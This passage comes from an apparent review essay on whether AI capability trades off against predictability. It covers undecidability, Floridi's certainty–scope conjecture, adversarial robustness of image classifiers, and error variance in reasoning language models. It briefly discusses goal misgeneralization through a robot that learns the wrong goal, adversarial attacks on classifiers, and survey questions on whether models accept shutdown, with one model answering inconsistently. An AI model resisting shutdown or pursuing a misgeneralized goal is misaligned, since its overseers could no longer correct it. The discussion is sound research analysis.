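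One reader objected that people can also predict where a pinball will end up without knowing its path. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish. For Kasparov, the odds of each move are not enough, and the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

In cases like this, a stronger player makes a win easier to predict, so V approaches 1 and Q approaches 0. But the observer has to know the goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, argue that for trained systems, assuming the observer knows the goal assumes what needs to be shown. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it leaves the labyrinth and gets some red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Finding the red square and being on red ground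 are both goals that fit its behavior in training. To find out which goal it has, an observer would already need to know what it will do with the paint.

The strongest objection to relying on outcomes is that an observer may be wrong about the system's goal. A more capable robot achieves its goal more reliably, whatever the goal is, so an observer who has the goal wrong will be more confident in a wrong prediction. The difficulty here is predicting what goal training has produced, which can be hard with a weak system too.

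### What no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the code of any program, checks whether that program would stop if given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would run forever if the procedure's answer was that it stops, and would stop if the answer was that it runs forever. The procedure would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

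Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in 2021. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the argument, an AI program could run an arbitrary computation and harm people only if that computation stops. A procedure that correctly sorted all such programs into safe and unsafe would therefore determine whether any given computation stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

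But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. A procedure that can also answer "don't know" could always be right when it answers "safe" or "unsafe". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators, because they need to verify only the one they designed.

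A designer can guarantee some things about a program even if part of it is unpredictable. Suppose a very complicated planner chooses a delivery robot's speed. The last few lines of the robot's program replace any speed command above 2 meters per second with 2, and set the speed to zero if the planner takes longer than a tenth of a second. Anyone who reads those lines can see that the program will never command more than 2 meters per second, whatever the planner does.

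The example also counts against Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability rules out completely safe AI, because an action can be impossible to predict and still certain to stay within a limit. Choosing the limit is difficult. It is easy to write code that limits a robot to 2 meters per second but hard to write code that keeps it from harming anyone, and a slow robot can still cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

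Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that highly intelligent systems can probably carry out any computation, as language models with external memory already can. They conclude that unpredictability is the default and that developers have to show how to avoid it. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't support a tradeoff, because very simple programs can also carry out any computation. Undecidability therefore appears at a low level of capability and does not get worse as capability rises.

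Real systems also have time limits. If a program must stop after a million steps, running it for a million steps shows what it does. The remaining problem is time, because for some programs there may be no faster way to find out than running them, a property Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Even then, a less detailed forecast may take little computation. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata whose detailed behavior nobody can predict without running every step, they built simpler ones that reproduce the large-scale behavior.

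#### Can a system predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple procedure can predict with certainty whether an individual intelligent system will act safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If such a procedure existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the result early, which would contradict the assumption. They suspect that this reflects a general tradeoff between intelligence and predictability.

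The argument is flawed because knowing which decision a system will make is different from knowing that the decision will fall within some range. A chess program can be guaranteed to choose a legal move before its search has determined which one. Similarly, a safety procedure could establish that every option open to a system is acceptable without determining which one it will choose.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument does not cover probabilistic forecasts, since people often predict their own choices fairly confidently. They think such forecasts would need provable error margins before anyone relied on them for very powerful AI, and they know of no reliable way to get these, which is a gap in present methods. Since Q measures probabilistic forecasts, the argument puts no lower limit on it.

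### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a tradeoff in the form of an inequality. According to Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, every "sufficiently expressive" AI system M satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k,

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all systems. The other two terms have these definitions:

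- Certainty, C(M), is 1 minus the system's probability of error on its worst input. It equals 1 only if the system is always right on every input.
- Scope, S(M), is K(I) + K(O), where I is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a full description of something.

If the conjecture were true, a system with a scope greater than k could never be perfectly reliable. Floridi contrasts Coq, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check, with AlphaCode, a model that writes programs for many kinds of problem but cannot guarantee that they work. He supports the conjecture with several established results, including the difficulty of verifying complex programs and the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method is best at every task. He leaves open whether the inequality can be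 proved and suspects that it is only an empirical regularity.

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves the inequality as written for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the "prefix" version, no valid program can be the beginning of another, so every program has at least one bit. The input and output sets then contribute at least one bit each, which makes S at least 2 and C at most k/2, or less than one half. Every system the conjecture covers would therefore have to be wrong more than half the time on its worst input, and a pocket calculator, which Floridi treats as a model of certainty, would violate the inequality.

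Immediato constructs a counterexample to the "plain" version. It is a program that gives the specified correct answer to each input, with a finite set of outputs whose shortest description is longer than k bits. The program's certainty is 1 and its scope exceeds k. The same construction works for any larger constant because descriptions can be arbitrarily long.

Floridi could respond that these programs are not "sufficiently expressive", a term the conjecture does not define. Immediato applies it to any system with finite sets of inputs and outputs and a definite answer for each input. The inequality might hold under a narrower definition, but that definition would have to exclude these programs for some reason other than that they make no errors.

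A more basic problem is that scope is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which reflects how hard a set is to describe and has little to do with how large or varied it is. "All texts of up to a million characters" describes an enormous set in a few words, while a list of a thousand random numbers takes much longer to specify. A program that copies any text it receives handles the enormous set perfectly. The inequality therefore does not capture the intuition behind it, that tasks involving the open world are harder to get right than narrow ones.

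An earlier reply, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025), objected that no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and concluded that nobody could test, prove or disprove the conjecture. The later disproof shows that this conclusion was wrong, because mathematicians can prove bounds on a quantity without being able to calculate it. The objection still holds in practice, since an engineer can't use this definition to work out a real system's scope. Floridi agrees that Shannon's measure of information, which Alberto Messina suggested, would be easier to use.

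Even if corrected, the conjecture would not be about predictability. A translation program that always fails on one known idiom and nowhere else has a certainty of zero, but anyone who knows about the idiom can predict exactly when the program will fail.

### What an observer can learn about a competent agent

The case of the red-paint robot raises the question of how much an agent's past behavior reveals about what it will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues answer this by bounding what the agent could prefer there, given that it understood the old environment.

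The bounds come from what the observer has not seen. In the example of the medical AI whose patients start taking a drug that sets their blood pressure to a new level, 40 of every 100 earlier patients already had that level. Treatment 1 worked for all 40, and treatment 0 worked for 20 of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at the new level, so the AI may believe that a treatment would work for any number of them, from none to all 60.

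The AI can therefore infer only that treatment 1 would help between 40 and 100 patients out of 100, and treatment 0 between 20 and 80. The advantage of treatment 1 ranges from 40 − 80 = −40 patients at worst to 100 − 20 = 80 at best. Dividing by 100 gives the earlier bounds of −0.4 and 0.8.

For a case like this, where the observer has no other information about the patient, the theorem reduces to a simple test. The observer can rule out decision d* if, for some other decision d,

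P_d(success and z) − P_d*(success and z) > 1 − P_d*(z).

Here z is the condition the new environment imposes, and P_d is the probability observed under decision d. The left side is the advantage of d that the observer has seen, and the right side is the share of cases the observer has not seen under d*. In the example, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the test fails. If 90 of every 100 patients already had the new blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 30, the advantage would be 0.5 and the unseen share 0.1. The observer could then be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

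Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when the observer can assume less. The table gives the lowest advantage the AI might assign to each treatment over the other. A value above zero would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the observer learns nothing from the data.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the old environment exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
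| Its beliefs are within 0.1 of the observed probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a related goal, which is met at least 90% of the time when the intended goal is met | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a goal with no known relation to the intended one | −1 | −1 |

The values in the second row come from random sampling and slightly understate the effect. An exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

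In this model, competence makes an agent easier to predict. Bellot and colleagues note in a conference poster that relaxing the assumption of competence results in looser bounds. If the AI understands its old environment, the observer can use data from that environment to infer what it believes, whereas a confused AI could believe many more things. An agent that is competent in several environments is even easier to predict, because each one narrows down the beliefs it could have. For the red-paint robot, the observer would watch it in places where finding the square and painting the ground red would lead to different behavior.

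Competence here means having correct beliefs about familiar environments, which is narrower than having a high V. It also can't make up for missing information about the new environment. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however good the earlier data were. An observer also can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it means to be fair, that is, whether it believes a person's result would be the same if they belonged to a different group, because the observed data are always consistent with an agent that believes this.

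A more competent agent can also give an observer less data. The theorems require data on every decision, including the bad ones. An agent that has already found the best treatment and always chooses it produces no data about the alternatives, so the observer would need records from when it was still experimenting, or a separate trial.

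## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers can measure an image classifier's sensitivity one frequency at a time, as engineers do for a feedback loop. In 2019, researchers doing this found that training that made classifiers more stable at high frequencies made them less stable at low ones, a pattern like the waterbed effect. Later training methods improved stability at all frequencies, so total sensitivity was not fixed. Classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks still lose accuracy on ordinary images, but the loss has shrunk.

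### Sensitivity at each frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while the weave of a fabric has high ones. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad bands to fine lines, just as any disturbance to a feedback loop is a sum of waves.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured sensitivity with a chart called a Fourier heat map. They made it as follows:

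1. Choose a striped pattern with a single frequency and direction.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed size, and add it to or subtract it from each color channel of the test images.
3. Record the share of images that the classifier now gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for every frequency and direction, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies at the center.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the pattern typically changed a pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range. Yin and colleagues compared three networks. The first had natural training, on photographs without added noise. The second had Gaussian training, on photographs with random noise in every pixel. The third had adversarial training, in which an attack program keeps searching for small changes that cause errors and the network learns from the altered images.

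The naturally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of either of the others.

The networks showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 common types of corruption to the same photographs at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The last column covers AutoAugment, a training method discussed below.

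| Test images | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise (relatively high frequency) | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Fog (low frequency) | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast change (low frequency) | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

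The losses can be larger when the image changes are severe. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nicolas Ford and others in which adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe contrast change.

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information each network uses. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend on broad shapes and shading, which fog and contrast changes distort. They tested this by filtering high frequencies, which carry fine detail, out of images before passing them to a network. As they expected, accuracy rose on images with blur or noise and fell on images with fog or contrast changes.

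These networks have no feedback loop, so Bode's theorem does not apply to them and does not rule out a network that uses both fine detail and broad shapes.

### No fixed total

AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of transformed images. Its designers tuned the mixture for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast steps because the benchmark tests those changes. This reduced version was still more accurate than natural training on unaltered images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions. On the other corruption, pixelation, accuracy fell by about two points.

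The heat map was less favorable to AutoAugment, which made the network more sensitive at some frequencies. For the total to be fixed, these losses would have to balance the gains. Bode's integral fixes the average logarithm of sensitivity for a stable plant, and we can calculate a similar average by taking the geometric mean of the error rates on the 15 corruptions. Compared with natural training, this mean was 7% lower with adversarial training, 24% lower with Gaussian training and 40% lower with AutoAugment. The test is rough, since 15 corruptions don't cover the full range of frequencies, but it shows no sign of a conserved quantity.

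Frequency also does not explain some of the results. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. The heat map showed that the network became more stable at low frequencies, but it did worse on real fog than a naturally trained network. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the naturally trained network.

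A sensitivity function can predict the effect of any disturbance only because the loop is linear. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a heat map made by testing one pattern at a time may not predict the effect of fog, which combines many patterns. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a network has more difficulty learning to ignore low frequencies, because natural images are concentrated there.

#### Improvement across all frequencies

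One way around the tradeoff is to combine networks with different strengths. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, first made a network more stable at high frequencies by smoothing the output of its first layer during training. On photographs from 100 classes, this reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on unaltered images from 11.8% to 14.8%. They then trained one network for high-frequency corruptions and another, using contrast changes, for low-frequency ones, and averaged the two networks' predictions. The pair did better on corrupted images without losing accuracy on unaltered ones, but running two networks takes more computation.

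A single network can also improve at every frequency. AugMix, a successor to AutoAugment, applies several random chains of transformations to an image and blends the results. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added striped patterns of all frequencies to the AugMix transformations. The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

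| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Striped patterns, average over frequencies | Striped patterns, worst frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 27.0 | 46 | 88 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 28 | 83 |
| AugMix with striped patterns | 5.2 | 9.9 | 9 | 15 |

The peak fell along with the average, from 88% to 15%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered images. A waterbed effect would have raised the peak, so this result is the strongest evidence against a conserved quantity in image classifiers.

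The test favors the new method because the network had trained on similar patterns. But the test patterns were shifted relative to those in training, and the method kept its advantage when they were twice as strong as any used in training. Its average error there was 19%, compared with 68% for ordinary training. Compared with AugMix alone, the method did slightly worse on contrast changes and one type of noise, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error on unaltered images rose from 24.2% to 24.9%.

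Soklaski and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence scores match how often it is right. Calibration is closer than stability to predictability in the sense of Q, because someone can use a well-calibrated confidence score to forecast whether an answer is right. Calibration improved along with accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the calibration error fell from 23.6% with ordinary training to 7.6% with AugMix and 6.7% with the added patterns.

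### Resisting several kinds of attack

Unlike fog or noise, an attacker can choose whichever change causes the most errors. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that resistance to one kind of attack can rule out resistance to another. They use Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The first attacker, as in the original theorem, changes every feature slightly, which reverses the weak ones. The second can make only a limited total amount of change, but concentrating it all on the strong feature is enough to reverse it.

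Suppose the correct label is +1 and the first attacker reverses the weak features. The strong feature now usually points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the correct label is −1 and the second attacker reverses the strong feature, the result looks the same. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

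The conflict was much milder on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against small changes to every pixel and another against changes whose total size was limited. Against the attack used in its training, the first network was 71.0% accurate and the second was 66.2% accurate. Without any conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2% against an attacker who could choose either method. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. That was still far better than the 16.4% that the network trained only against small changes to every pixel scored against the same attacker.

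Attackers can also combine methods. A network trained against both small rotations and pixel changes was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. A high score against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten robust CIFAR-10 models with several kinds of attack and reports finding failures that a single kind would have missed.

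### Too much stability

A classifier can also be too stable. Changing about 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a good classifier should then change its answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits from the MNIST collection until people read them differently, while keeping each change within the limits researchers use to test robustness.

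One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered by a program within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand by a researcher, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even when the alteration had made that label wrong.

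Networks trained to be robust did worse on these images than ordinary ones. On images where changes of up to 0.3 had altered people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new answer 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. Training with rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

These results also weaken the case that image classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of at least 0.737 between different MNIST digits, yet people saw 21 of Tramèr's 100 digits as different digits after changes of at most 0.3 to any pixel. The distance between images in a collection can therefore be much larger than the distance between the classes as people see them.

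The conflict arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a measure placed every image of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any other digit, a classifier could keep the same label across the 3s and still change it when a 3 became a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had the measure could label each image by its nearest labeled example.

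More recent networks also differ from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the two classifiers chose different labels for every image. Exactly one of them agreed with each person's choice, so the average had to be about 50%.

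The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Someone who assumes that a robust classifier responds to images as a person does will therefore mispredict some of its answers.

### The accuracy gap in 2026

Robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attacks, with ordinary models. The table gives results in percent for attacks that can change every pixel slightly. The last column shows the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images between robust models and ordinary models of the same or similar design.

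| Image collection | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Average loss for similar designs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much robustness lowers performance, because the best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in design and sometimes in training data. It is still approximate, because about half of the robust models had no ordinary version with a published score and Bunzel compared them with a related design instead.

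The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. In 2019, the average robust ImageNet model was 25 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model to date. By 2024, the gap was under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points to 8. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so it doesn't show whether the gap kept narrowing.

Accuracy and robustness can also rise together across robust models. Among the four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images, the least accurate scored 71.0% on unaltered images and 42.2% under attack, while the most accurate scored 79.7% and 62.3%. The models differed in size, design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But it shows that better designs can improve both, even though adversarial training usually makes a given design less accurate.

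### What more data, computing power and better training can do

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger models and more data could raise robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

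loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, leaving E.

Using these results, they trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record. Training it took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% and that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and it assumes training methods do not improve.

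The predicted ceiling may reflect a flaw in the test more than a limit of neural networks. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. A network that saw these images as people do would therefore lose about ten percentage points for correct answers. Larger models and more data could still close some of the gap between 75% and 90%, but going beyond 90% would require a better test.

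Better training may be a less expensive way to improve both accuracy and robustness than adding computing power. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 images that a network labels correctly but mislabels under an attack a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the attack on these borderline images during training barely changed the network's robustness and, with an appropriate setting, improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images had therefore been reducing accuracy while adding little robustness. Wang and colleagues report that a training method based on this finding improves both accuracy and robustness compared with four standard methods.

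*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of adversarial training, adding hard examples to the training data raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. This gives a theoretical reason to treat hard images differently from easy ones.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, instead protect the most informative parts of each image. A person or another network marks the regions that matter for the label, such as a bird's head, and the training attacks can alter only the rest. The network can then learn from fragile details that adversarial training would normally destroy. Redgrave and Czajka report higher accuracy on unaltered images and equal or better robustness. Both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues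 used smaller networks than the one that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the gains may not carry over to the most robust models.

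## How the errors of language models change with scale and longer reasoning

A language model can answer the same question differently on every run, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. Some of a language model's errors repeat across runs, and others vary. In experiments on models from 2025, the share of error that varied grew as the models reasoned for longer. This share was smaller for larger models on easy questions, but similar or slightly larger on hard ones. A larger share does not necessarily make a model less predictable overall, because its total error may have fallen.

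### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Suppose someone asks a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias, the part that repeats. If its answers scatter, some of the error is variance, the part that changes from run to run. Statisticians have long split error this way, usually to compare networks that came from several rounds of the same training. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the split to repeated answers from one fixed model. They define

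error = bias² + variance, and error-incoherence = variance / error.

Error-incoherence is 0 when the model makes the same error on every run, and near 1 when almost all of the error changes from run to run.

The calculation is simplest for a task the model either passes or fails, such as writing a program that has to pass a test. Let p be the probability of success. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the target is always 1.

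- The average squared error is 1 − p, because each failure costs 1.
- The average result is p, which misses the target by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)².
- The variance is p(1 − p).

For a single task, dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence is the success rate. For a set of tasks, it is the chance that the model would succeed if it retried the task from a randomly chosen failed attempt. A high value can therefore be a sign of competence, because it means the model often succeeds when it retries tasks it has failed.

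### The share can rise while the amount falls

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions many times. The older model always succeeds on 60 questions and succeeds a quarter of the time on the other 40. The newer model always succeeds on 90 and succeeds half the time on the other 10.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected validity, V | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Total squared error | 30 | 5 |
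| Bias² | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The newer model has a third of the older model's variance but twice its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance did.

The variance also gives Q, the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows the exact success rate on every question but nothing about the individual run. Q is 7.5/100 = 0.075 for the older model and 0.025 for the newer one, so the newer model is more predictable by this measure. However, the upper limit on Q, V × (1 − V), has also fallen, from 0.21 to 0.0475. As a share of that limit, Q has risen from 36% to 53%.

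Both comparisons matter in practice. Suppose a company has a person check every question on which the model sometimes fails. The newer model fails less often and needs only 10 checks, compared with 40 for the older one. But half of the checks on the newer model would find nothing wrong, compared with a quarter on the older one, because each of the newer model's failures is harder to predict.

### Longer reasoning

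Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. All of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks were of four kinds:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search.
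- MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from which they took 100 in each of 57 subjects.
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 software problems that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass.
- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off or having its goals changed.

The study collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, it tested each question with ten different sets of example questions placed before it, one set at a time, and took three answers with each set. Some of the variance on these benchmarks therefore comes from changes in the prompt, not only from chance. In a check with o3-mini, estimates for a whole benchmark stabilized at around 30 samples, but estimates for single questions may need more.

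For the software problems, they scored each test as passed or failed, as in the calculation above. For the multiple-choice questions, they prompted the commercial models to give a probability for each option. Their main results on these questions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of error that becomes very large when a model gives the right option a probability near zero. With this measure, error-incoherence only approximates the chance of success on a second try, but they found the same pattern with the Brier score.

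For every model and kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. In one extreme case, when asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper thought the finding trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean more variance. A question that the model always gets wrong adds only to bias, and a very hard benchmark could consist entirely of such questions.

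Hägele and colleagues tested the role of difficulty by comparing runs on the same question. They divided the runs on each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. Groups with the same accuracy can differ in this way. For example, if short runs always succeed on half of the questions and always fail on the rest, while long runs succeed half the time on every question, both groups are 50% accurate, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions likewise scored about the same as shorter ones but varied more.

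This comparison rules out differences in question difficulty as the cause of the variation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes it. The variation could come from the questions, since for many of them a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support almost any. Uncertainty could also cause both the long reasoning and the variation, if a model that is undecided between two answers writes more and is more likely to change its choice. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, so length alone cannot explain the variation.

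### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then ran the smaller Qwen3 models on the same groups. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the questions that needed the least reasoning, variance fell faster than bias as the models grew, so error-incoherence fell. On the questions that needed the most, bias fell about as fast as it did on those that needed the least, but variance fell much more slowly, so error-incoherence rose.

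The pattern was similar on GPQA. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to write out their steps. In Meta's Llama 3 models, however, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. On both benchmarks, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

These results are noisy. RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the increases for Qwen3 look like chance. He accepts the increase for Gemma 3 but notes that it is slight and appears in only one of five groups of MMLU questions, while error-incoherence fell with model size in the other four.

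Even if the increases are real, they are not evidence of a tradeoff between capability and predictability, because larger models generally had less bias and less variance. At most, variance fell more slowly than bias on hard questions.

### A small optimizer and a survey

A second experiment used much smaller networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a network learning to pursue a goal gets the goal right before or after it becomes reliable at pursuing it. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained the networks to predict the next step from the current position.

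Each network then searched for the minimum from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each and using its own predictions throughout. Bias here is the distance between the network's average end point and the true minimum, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to reach it reliably.

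This is the clearest effect of size in the paper, but it concerns how end points vary between starting points rather than between reruns. The networks always chose their most probable output, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed exactly the same path. A forecaster with enough data could in principle learn which starting points lead to bad results, so this variance doesn't set a lower bound on Q the way random variation between reruns would.

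The paper also reports a 2023 survey of 15 people. Four chose 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models, five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. None of the 15 knew the hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living things, AI models and organizations.

In the survey, an entity was coherent if one fixed goal could explain its behavior and that behavior did not undermine itself. A large company with many aims may rank below a thermostat by that standard and still deliver every parcel on time. The survey is therefore evidence about how people see intelligent things, but it provides very little evidence about whether the errors those things make vary from one attempt to the next.

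### Why the varying share might grow

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the variation, but they offer two possible reasons. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, moving from state to state as it writes, and only a tiny fraction of such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training does not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agrees that nearly every useful property is rare, and says that developers have to work hard for all of them. This rarity may explain why it is hard to make a model pursue a goal reliably, but not why that should be harder than giving it the right goal.

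The other reason is that small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions are irreversible. This is plausible, but accumulation alone does not increase variance's share of the error, because consistent errors add up faster than random ones, which partly cancel. Suppose each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)². After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so variance makes up 91% of the error. After 1,000 steps, they are 1,000 and 10,000, and variance makes up only 9%.

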